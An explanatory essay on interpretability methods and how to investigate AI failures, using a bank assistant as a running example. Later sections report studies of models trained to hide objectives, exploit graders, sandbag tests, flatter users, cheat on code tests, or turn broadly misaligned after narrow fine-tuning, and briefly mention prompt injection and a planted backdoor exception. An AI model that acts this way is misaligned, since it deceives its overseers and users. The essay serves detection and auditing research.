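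Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this restored at least 75% of the lost performance and switching the weight on everywhere else instead restored at most 25%. To exclude vague rules, they rejected any that applied to more than half of the text.

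On new text, reliable rules existed for about 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and 10% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but even in small models built to be readable, most nonzero weights have no short description that passes the test. A rule that passes shows only when a weight matters, not everything the weight does.

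### Superposition

A dense model already in use is hard to explain mainly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many neurons.

Suppose a layer of a bank's assistant has two neurons but must represent three topics: mortgages, refunds and complaints. The layer can represent each topic as a different combination of the two activations, and add the combinations when a message covers more than one topic.

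| Topics in the message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 1 | 0 |
| Refund | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Complaint | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Mortgage and refund | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron represents a single topic. When neuron 1 is at −0.5, the message could be about a refund or a complaint, and an engineer has to check both neurons to tell which. This works well when most messages are about one topic, but it fails when all three topics occur together, because the values cancel and leave the layer in the same state as if the message had mentioned none of them. If such messages are rare, the network loses little accuracy and can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Large models have many thousands of neurons and represent far more concepts, so nobody can identify the combinations just by looking at the neuron values.

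A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training typically minimises a sum of the form

‖x − x̂‖² + λS,

where x is the list of original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, S is a penalty that grows with the activity of the features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A high λ leaves fewer active features for a person to read, but the rebuilt activations match the original less closely.

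In the example, a good autoencoder would find one feature for each topic. For a message about a mortgage and a refund, it would switch on two features at full strength, which add up to 0.5 and 0.87. But a single extra feature for "mortgage refunds", with those same values, would rebuild the activations just as well with half the activity. If such messages were common, the penalty would favour the extra feature, even though the network had only added two topics together. The features may therefore reflect how researchers trained the autoencoder as well as how the original network works.

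By mid-2024 researchers had used autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. They name a feature by reading passages of text in which it is active. Barez and colleagues list several known faults. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

Sparse autoencoders may be less necessary than many researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers who trace circuits through the neurons themselves avoid the error that autoencoders introduce when they reconstruct that activity, but they still have to work out what each neuron contributes.

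### Tracing one answer

Features describe what a layer represents, but not how the model computes its answer from them. In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present a method for tracing this computation. They first build a replacement model, in which readable features replace the MLP neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of the MLP layers from their input. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every layer after it. The researchers can then graph how the features influenced one another for a particular prompt.

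In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin, as well as a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step for the state, even though it also had a shortcut.

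The replacement model is a rough copy of the original. For a small test model with 18 layers, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the prompts. This was a fairly hard test, since the researchers chose tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study one prompt, they add a correction at each step so that the result matches the original exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, which are called error nodes.

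The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. A graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there. Gao and colleagues report that later work in 2025 made progress on explaining attention, although the results were usually not simple circuits.

Even for a short prompt, a graph of the network's computation can have millions of connections. The researchers typically remove nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour they can explain by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, and people group and label the important ones by hand.

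Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement, which they say is hard to quantify, and it applies to one model from October 2024. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the model wrote rhyming poems, they found features for the planned rhyme in about half of them. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

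A replacement model can also reach the same answer by a different route. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy network whose computation the researchers knew. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the right outputs but hid the chain. In the Dallas example, the equivalent error would be a graph that showed only the direct path to Austin. An engineer relying on that graph would not expect changing the Texas features to affect the answer. Experiments on the original model can expose such errors. Ameisen and colleagues found that the original model mostly reacted as their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

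### Must a simple explanation be wrong somewhere?

Some of these limits are practical and may ease. If a large model contained a million circuits (nobody knows the number) and each took a researcher a day, interpreting them all by hand would take more than 4,000 working years. Automation could shorten the work, as it did when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a language model to describe weights. Faster training methods and better replacement models would also help.

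Another argument says that some failures are unavoidable however good the methods become. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats both the model and its explanation as functions that produce an output for every input. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. If f is the model and g is an explanation, then

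if K(g) < K(f), there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that g is simpler than f but agrees with it on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f. That would make K(f) no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g was simpler. (Rao's version also subtracts a small constant, which allows for differences between programming languages.)

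The proof is sound, but its implications for a real network depend on its premises. In the proof, a network's simplicity depends on the length of the shortest program that computes the same function (K), not on its number of weights. A very short program can perfectly explain a network with a billion weights if the network has only learned to add two numbers. No general method can compute K, so engineers usually can't find out how short a perfect explanation of their model could be.

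Even a short program can be hard for people to understand, while a telephone directory is easy to use despite containing too much information to compress into a few lines. A large language model encodes a great many separate facts, so a complete account of it would almost certainly be long, but parts of that account might be as easy to use as a directory.

In practice, the premise that matters most is that the explanation must be right about every possible input. Suppose a network follows the bank's five-line credit rule exactly, except that it approves any application whose reference number is one particular string of 40 digits. The five lines are a simpler explanation of the network, but they are wrong about that one number. The error has no effect if nobody ever uses the number, but it is the most important fact about the model if an attacker planted the exception and knows the number.

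*The Explainability Trilemma*, an article on the assurance of AI systems, makes the same distinction. It gives the example of a model that reads retinal scans. An explanation of this model might fail only for combinations of measurements that no eye can have. The explanation would then be accurate for every real patient until the hospital bought a different scanner or began to treat a different population. Rao's claim that the average error must also be above zero doesn't follow if the explanation and the model disagree only on inputs that never occur.

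How often a short explanation fails depends on how much regularity the model has. At one extreme, a bank could make decisions with no regularity by tossing a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant. It could record the results in a table with one bit for each combination. There are too few short programs for any of them to match the coin tosses well by luck. A calculation based on Rao's proof shows that every program shorter than about 188,000 bits will almost certainly be wrong about more than a quarter of the combinations. Rao states this for programs nearly as long as the table, but the proof supports it only up to about 18% of the table's length. A trained network is very different from such a table, because it must learn regularities to predict new cases correctly.

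A narrower explanation can be both simple and accurate. Suppose a network's credit score changes by at most 2 points for each percentage point of credit use. If an applicant's score is 640, the statement "the score is 640" remains accurate to within 10 points when their credit use changes by up to 5 percentage points and everything else stays the same. People can use this statement without understanding the rest of the network. Rao proves a more general version of this result, which helps explain why a local explanation can succeed where a global one fails.

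Even rare errors in an explanation may matter to an investigator. If an assistant answers 100,000 messages a day and an explanation is wrong for one message in 100,000, it will make about one error a day. That accuracy would be excellent for most purposes, but an incident investigation starts with a message that went wrong, often because it was unusual, and such a message is more likely than a random one to be one the explanation gets wrong. An explanation's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers the failure under investigation.

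### Different circuits for the same behaviour

The simplicity argument concerns only outputs. Two explanations can agree about every output that researchers have checked and still describe different mechanisms.

Drori found a clear case with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was a man's and the other a woman's. A circuit could therefore get the right answer in two ways:

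- It could identify the gender of the first name and choose the matching pronoun.
- It could identify the gender of the second name and choose the opposite pronoun.

The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. In "when Leo was at the store, Samuel urged", the first method still gives "him", but the second gives "her". The full model was right 81% of the time on these sentences and 89% of the time when the names had different genders, so it can't have relied on the second method alone.

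Drori ran the pruning program 100 times on the same model, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. In 77 runs it found a circuit that performed well on the mixed sentences. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched, while others did much better. A researcher who ran the program only once could have published a small, readable circuit that misrepresented the model, and the pruning score would not have revealed the error.

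Deleting parts makes this problem worse, because two deleted parts may have opposite effects that cancel out. In the discussion below Drori's post, a researcher who works on a related method recommends deleting many combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts, chosen at random or specifically to break the circuit. A faithful circuit should pass most of these tests. Drori took another approach, finding an input on which the rival circuits disagree and running the full model on it, but this can only decide between circuits that somebody has thought of.

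Sometimes two explanations of a model's answer are both partly right. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time. An engineer who found and blocked only one of these paths might see the model still answer "Austin" and wrongly conclude that the blocked path had played no part.

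### Complete understanding or useful results

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is still a sensible goal. Barez and colleagues call the pursuit of this goal "ambitious interpretability". They contrast it with "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a safety problem and judges methods by how well they perform on a measurable proxy for that problem.

Gao and colleagues are on the ambitious side. They hope to build sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for patterns in their circuits that also occur in larger, dense models. It is encouraging that an explanation of a sparse model predicted a bracket-counting error that dense models also made. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers admits that sparse training has a "terrible cost" and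 says they accept it to get clean circuits.

The best reason to aim for a complete explanation is that people often want to know what a model does not contain. For instance, a developer might want to rule out a hidden tendency to deceive users. Most methods for finding circuits start from a behaviour researchers already have in mind, so they can't produce a global account of the model, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out. The same weakness appeared on a small scale with the poems. When the tools found no sign of planning, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or the tools had missed it. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

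The pragmatic case rests mainly on the resources full explanation would require and on the results so far. The most complete circuits come from small models doing simple tasks, and the methods that work on commercial models leave much unexplained. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit the ambitious programme. For large models, they propose using fewer resources to "understand less", by training a sparse model to imitate a dense one only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that test for deception or refusal.

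In a small experiment, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one with four layers, and added "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark into the signal for a single one and carried the change across the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

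Pragmatic methods can also fail, because a substitute task may not resemble the real problem closely enough. A detector that finds deception in staged examples might miss it in deployment, and people who trust the detector could be worse off than with no detector. Barez and colleagues list poor substitutes among the field's unsolved problems, and they list false confidence among the risks of using the field's methods for safety.

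How much this dispute matters depends on what someone wants to claim. A developer who wants to declare that a model contains no dangerous mechanism would need something close to the complete account that the ambitious researchers hope for. A bank that wants to know why its assistant quoted the wrong mortgage limit can test one suspected cause at a time and leave most of the network unexplained.

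## What can a partial explanation show about a failure?

A partial interpretation can establish a good deal about a failure if the question is narrow enough. Suppose the bank's assistant has overstated several customers' mortgage limits, and the logs show that an outdated lending document was in the model's input in most of those conversations. The document may have caused the errors, but this is only a correlation. Questions about large mortgages may both bring the document into the input and make the model more likely to err.

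Experiments can support stronger claims. If engineers remove the document, change nothing else, and the error disappears, the document is necessary for the error. If they add it to a conversation that had gone well and the error appears, it is sufficient. Both claims hold only under the conditions of the test, such as the model version and the wording of the question. If two documents contain the old limit, each may be sufficient and neither necessary.

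The choice of experiment depends on what investigators can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish white-box access (to the weights and training data), grey-box access (to logs, prompts and other deployment records) and black-box access (to inputs and outputs only).

| Question | Method | Access | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input mattered? | Feature attribution: divide the output among the inputs | Black-box for SHAP, white-box for methods that use gradients | This input accounts for so much of the gap between this output and the average |
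| Which input mattered? | Removal and replay: change one input and run the system again | Black-box for the user's message, grey-box for documents and instructions | The failure needs this input, under these conditions |
| Which internal state was present? | Probe: train a small classifier to read the model's activations | White-box (weights) | The activations contained this information |
| Which part caused the output? | Activation patching: copy an activation from one run into another | White-box (weights) | This part carried the error in these runs |
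| Which training data produced the tendency? | Training-data attribution: estimate each example's effect, then retrain | White-box (weights and data) | The tendency doesn't arise without these examples |
| What changed between versions? | Model comparison: find internal differences and alter them | White-box (weights of both versions) | Altering this feature produces or removes the behaviour |

### Which input mattered?

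SHAP calculates its attributions with the Shapley value, a formula from 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φ_j is the share of feature j, p is the number of features, and S stands for each set of features that excludes j. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do among applicants in general. The second bracket is the change in this average when the applicant's value for feature j becomes known. The first bracket weights these changes so that the total is their average over every order in which the features could become known.

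Suppose a credit model uses only two features, missed payments and credit use.

| What is known about the applicant | Average predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| A missed payment | 22% |
| High credit use | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

If the missed payment becomes known first, it adds 12 percentage points and credit use then adds 8. In the other order, credit use adds 4 and the missed payment adds 16. The missed payment's share is the average of 12 and 16, or 14 points, and credit use's share is the average of 8 and 4, or 6 points. Together, the two shares add up to the 20-point gap between this applicant and the average.

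An applicant can't infer from a Shapley value whether a small reduction in credit use would lower the predicted risk, because the value compares the applicant with the average and doesn't measure the effect of changing their current credit use. For example, in a network where credit use affects the risk independently of everything else, credit use of 30% might add 12 points. If that is also the average for all applicants, its attribution is zero. At 25% it might add only 4 points, so an investigator who took the zero to mean that credit use didn't matter would miss an 8-point effect.

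*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the output and the average, and linear if, when features don't interact, each receives the attribution it would have alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. For models as flexible as neural networks, the paper shows that two models can have identical attributions for an applicant and behave in opposite ways when one feature changes slightly.

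Someone might use the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time when the output would rise and 50% of the time when it would fall, which adds up to 100%. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total for every model in the class. This worst-case result doesn't apply to simple models such as linear formulas, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found unreliable inferences in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials that had interpreted Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's result.

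Another problem is that retraining a model can change how correlated features rank in importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed could reverse the ranking of some features in 68% of 77 public datasets. If income and debt are strongly correlated, one model may rely mostly on income and another, equally accurate, mostly on debt. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change when the bank retrains. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the 68% needs confirmation, but the argument is sound. A bank investigating a refusal should therefore explain the model that made the decision, since an explanation of its replacement may give a different cause.

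For questions about what would have happened, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model many times. The bank can test its outdated document in this way:

1. Engineers restore the failed conversation, including its instructions, retrieved documents, history, model version and settings. Exponent (2026), a failure-analysis consultancy, also recommends fixing the random seed, which makes chance choices repeatable.
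2. They run the conversation unchanged many times, with different seeds, to measure how often the error occurs.
3. They replace the outdated document with the current one and run the conversation equally often.
4. They add the outdated document to conversations that had gone well and see whether the error appears.

If the error occurs in 40 of 100 unchanged runs but in none of 100 runs with the current document, the outdated document was clearly necessary for most of the errors. The remaining error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If an error occurs on average once in 200 runs, 100 runs will contain no errors about 61% of the time even when the engineers have fixed nothing. They would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

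Replay can also rule out a cause while the mechanism remains unknown. Suppose the engineers replace the entire retrieval store with a clean copy, and the wrong figure still appears in 41 of 100 runs. The error can occur without the original store, so tampering with the store can't be the whole explanation. The engineers still don't know whether the figure comes from the system prompt, the loan calculator or the model's weights, but they can test each in turn.

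### Which internal state was present, and which part caused the output?

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To find out whether the model's activations distinguish outdated documents from current ones, engineers could record the activations at one layer in 1,000 conversations with outdated documents and 1,000 with current ones. They would then fit a formula of the form

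score = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If a high score correctly identifies outdated documents in new conversations, the activations contain information about the documents' age.

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model used it. A year printed at the top of a document will leave some trace in the activations whether or not it affects the answer. Barez and colleagues note that researchers catalogued much information of this kind between 2016 and 2019, and that what its presence proves still needs careful thought. The probe may also have learned some other difference between the outdated and current documents. If the outdated documents are longer, it may only measure length. Engineers can check this by matching the documents for length and by training a second probe on randomly assigned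 labels. If the second probe fits its labels as well as the first, the first probe's fit is little evidence of what the activations contain.

Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects the answer. It needs two runs that differ in one respect, such as a failing run with the outdated document and a good run with the current one. Engineers copy the activations of one part of the network from the failing run into the good run and let the rest of the calculation continue. If the wrong figure appears, that part's state was sufficient to cause the error in the good run. They then copy the same part's activations from the good run into the failing run. If the wrong figure disappears, the faulty state was necessary for the error.

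The effect is rarely all or nothing, so researchers often express it as a fraction:

effect = (patched − good) / (failing − good).

Suppose the model gives the wrong figure a probability of 0.80 in the failing run and 0.05 in the good run. Copying one layer's activations from the failing run into the good run raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.65, which is 80% of the difference between the runs (0.60 / 0.75). The engineers then know that most of the error passes through that layer, but they don't know what the activations represent or how earlier layers produced them.

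A negative result from patching is harder to interpret than a positive one, because more than one path in the model may lead to the error, just as more than one path led to the answer "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Engineers have to patch parts in combination as well as individually before they can rule any of them out.

### Which training data produced the tendency?

An investigator with the training data can ask which examples made a particular output more likely. TracIn, one of the methods in Barez and colleagues' survey, estimates this from the steps of training. Each step adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on some training examples. The gradient is the list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. If z is a training example and z′ is the failed answer, training on z reduces the loss on z′ by approximately

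η × [ gradient for z ] · [ gradient for z′ ],

where η is the size of the training step and the dot means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up. A lower loss on the failed answer means that the model has become more likely to give it. With only two weights, a training example with gradient (3, 1) and a failed answer with gradient (2, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. At a step size of 0.01, training on this example lowers the loss on the failed answer by 0.05. An example with gradient (−1, 4) gives −6 and makes the failed answer less likely.

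TracIn adds up estimates of each training example's influence across copies of the model saved at different stages of training, then ranks the examples by how much they may have contributed to the failure. To show that the top-ranked examples were necessary for the failure, the developer has to retrain the model without them and check whether it still tends to fail in the same way. This is practical for a short round of fine-tuning but very expensive for a large model's original training. The ranking can also mislead when thousands of examples reinforce the same behavior, because each has little influence and removing the top ten may change nothing.

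### What changed between versions?

When a system starts failing after an update, investigators can run the same inputs through the old and new versions and compare the outputs. If they have the weights of both, they can also compare internal activations. OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly more broadly.

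Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One version that had learned only bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. To find the internal change responsible, the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder and compared the models in four steps:

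1. They recorded how active each of 2.1 million features was on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning.
2. They selected 1,000 features from among those whose activity had risen most.
3. They strengthened these features in the original GPT-4o to see which produced misaligned answers, and weakened the most effective ones in the fine-tuned models.
4. They interpreted the ten most effective features by reading the texts in which each was most active.

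The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were related to sarcasm. The increase in step 2 is only a correlation, but the experiments in step 3 support a causal claim. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice. These characters also do other harmful things, which would explain why the misbehaviour spread.

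The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the ordinary tests showed no misalignment at that level. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. Because the researchers trained a separate model on each mixture, this part of the study is also direct evidence of the data's effect.

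Training on only about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, although the original fault had nothing to do with health. A successful repair therefore doesn't identify the cause. A developer who had fixed the model with health advice might have wrongly concluded that bad health advice had caused the misalignment.

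Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, have since found similar features outside OpenAI, in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open training dataset for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. It is therefore plausible that the features come from such stories, but only training a model without the stories could show that they are necessary.

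Strengthening any feature far enough may disrupt a model, so these experiments need a comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls for a matched random control, an equally large change in a random direction. If the random change produces the same bad answers, the feature has no special role. The paper also identifies the persona pattern in a model before anyone has made it misaligned. This is better evidence that the pattern is a cause, since a pattern found only afterwards could be a by-product of the misalignment.

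Wang and colleagues concede that their investigation was relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could easily reproduce it and were comparing models separated by a short round of fine-tuning. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. But someone would have had to read through the list and recognise that the feature was important.

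### Blind tests

In most of this research, the investigators know what they are looking for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden fault, and another group has to find it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams searched for the hidden objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which mattered more, and a single team's result would be weak evidence anyway.

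Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, so that it could be repeated many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, but the success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to success. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, however, so the figures may be too favourable.

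The internal methods had less encouraging results in a larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An AI investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

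The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the most useful tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. The best three tools all prompted the model in varied ways and required no access to its internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. A tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have.

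Some of the internal tools helped with particular faults. In one set of runs, the investigator discovered a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation once in 16 attempts with chat alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 times with each of two prompting tools. In another case, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems. These were closely related to the hidden fault, which was cheating on the tests that check code, but the investigator didn't draw the right conclusion. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the evidence.

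The investigator's success depended heavily on how the developers had trained the fault into the model. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools gave worse results than chat alone. A method that works on one kind of planted fault may be useless for another. AuditBench also had no tool for searching the training data, which may partly explain why access to a model's internals helped less there than in the 2025 game.

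*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute experiment on whether investigators can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A team received five models, two of which had been trained to underperform. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. After further work in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

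Probes gave a useful signal on one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't show that a model had been sandbagging. The study included too few models to measure how reliable any method is. The group that made the models was also trying to deceive the investigators, so accidental faults may be easier to find.

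In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a more precise test that is closer to the bank's credit decisions. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to hidden rules. Each model received ten facts about a case, and its rule depended on one to four of them. They trained some models to give their true reasons, some to give false reasons and some to give none. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In most conditions, it also saw the results of one tool.

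| Share of decisions predicted correctly | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact influenced the decision, helped in all three cases, but only by four to six percentage points. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. The scores that the tools gave each fact show why. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation in scores depended on whether the fact was part of the hidden rule. For the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, 2% depended on this, while 47% depended on which fact was being scored.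 The logit lens showed what the model was representing, but little about what determined the decision.

The weak results in *Pando* are more worrying because its models were small and its rules artificial, and real faults are usually less tidy. An incident investigator has one advantage over the players of these games. The failure has already happened, and the logs may record when, so the search can start from a known wrong answer instead of from every fault the model might have.

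### Checks against false confidence

An explanation can also fail to draw attention to the real cause. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on misleading signals planted in the data. They tested whether three kinds of post-hoc explanation would reveal the signals to somebody who didn't know about them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions sometimes also pointed to a misleading signal in models that didn't use it. These methods are several years old, but the test design is still useful. Before a bank relies on an explanation tool, it can plant an outdated document in a test copy of its system and check whether staff find it using the tool. It should also try the tool on a copy without the planted document, to check for false alarms. The sandbagging team's three false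 accusations showed up only because the game included models that weren't sandbagging.

A readable explanation can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed 3,800 participants models that predicted apartment prices. Some participants could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others saw only the results. Those who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Staff who review an assistant's answers could guard against this by working out the expected answer themselves before looking at any explanation.

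Organisations can also manipulate explanations. Huang and Hooker altered a model for pricing car insurance so that a standard plot, the partial dependence plot, showed almost no effect of the driver's age. The plot assigns each age in turn to every customer on record and averages the predictions. This creates impossible customers, such as a young driver with decades of experience. The researchers changed the model's predictions only for such cases, which flattened the plot but hardly changed the prices for real customers. They recommend checking the prices that real groups of customers receive, because this trick can't hide them.

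An investigator who finds a plausible cause should also check whether a simpler method, given the same number of attempts, would find it. Zhong and colleagues warn that an internal tool may seem successful when asking the model ordinary questions would have revealed the same fault. In their tests, the model's stated reasons were more useful than any internal tool when they were true, but worse than no reasons when they were false. An investigator can't tell whether the reasons are true just by reading them.

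The most direct way to check an explanation is to use it to predict results that nobody has seen. If the bank's engineers blame the outdated document, they can write down which archived conversations should produce a wrong limit when rerun. They should include some conversations in which the document never appeared. If those also produce the wrong limit, the document may still have caused the original complaint, but the bank has a second fault to find before it restores the service.

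## Is a model's written reasoning evidence of why it acted?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. When the bank's assistant overstates a mortgage limit, this reasoning may give the engineers an explanation before they run any experiments. If it includes "the lending guide allows five times income", they can immediately look for an outdated guide.

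In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want investigators to have a model's written reasoning after an AI agent fails. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a bank account. The reasoning might show, for example, how an instruction hidden in a web page misdirected an agent, but public incident databases usually lack it because it can contain sensitive information.

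People use the word "reasoning" for three kinds of text, which differ in value as evidence:

- **Reasoning written before the action.** The model reads this text back as it generates the answer, so the text can have affected the answer.
- **An explanation requested afterwards.** If staff ask the assistant why it quoted the wrong figure, it generates new text. This text can't have affected the earlier answer, and it may be only a plausible guess from the conversation.
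- **A summary shown in place of the original.** Some services hide the original reasoning and display a shorter version. If the summary doesn't mention the lending guide, the bank can't tell whether the original did.

### Why a model may need to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the original reasoning can be informative. One is that a model may need it to do a hard task. In a transformer, the calculation for each token runs only from the first layer to the last, so the model can use a late layer's result in an early layer only by writing it as a token and then reading that token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. To combine two incomes, three debts and a change in interest rates, the assistant may need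 to write down subtotals, and an engineer can check each one.

The other reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is a weaker reason for trust, because further training could remove the habit.

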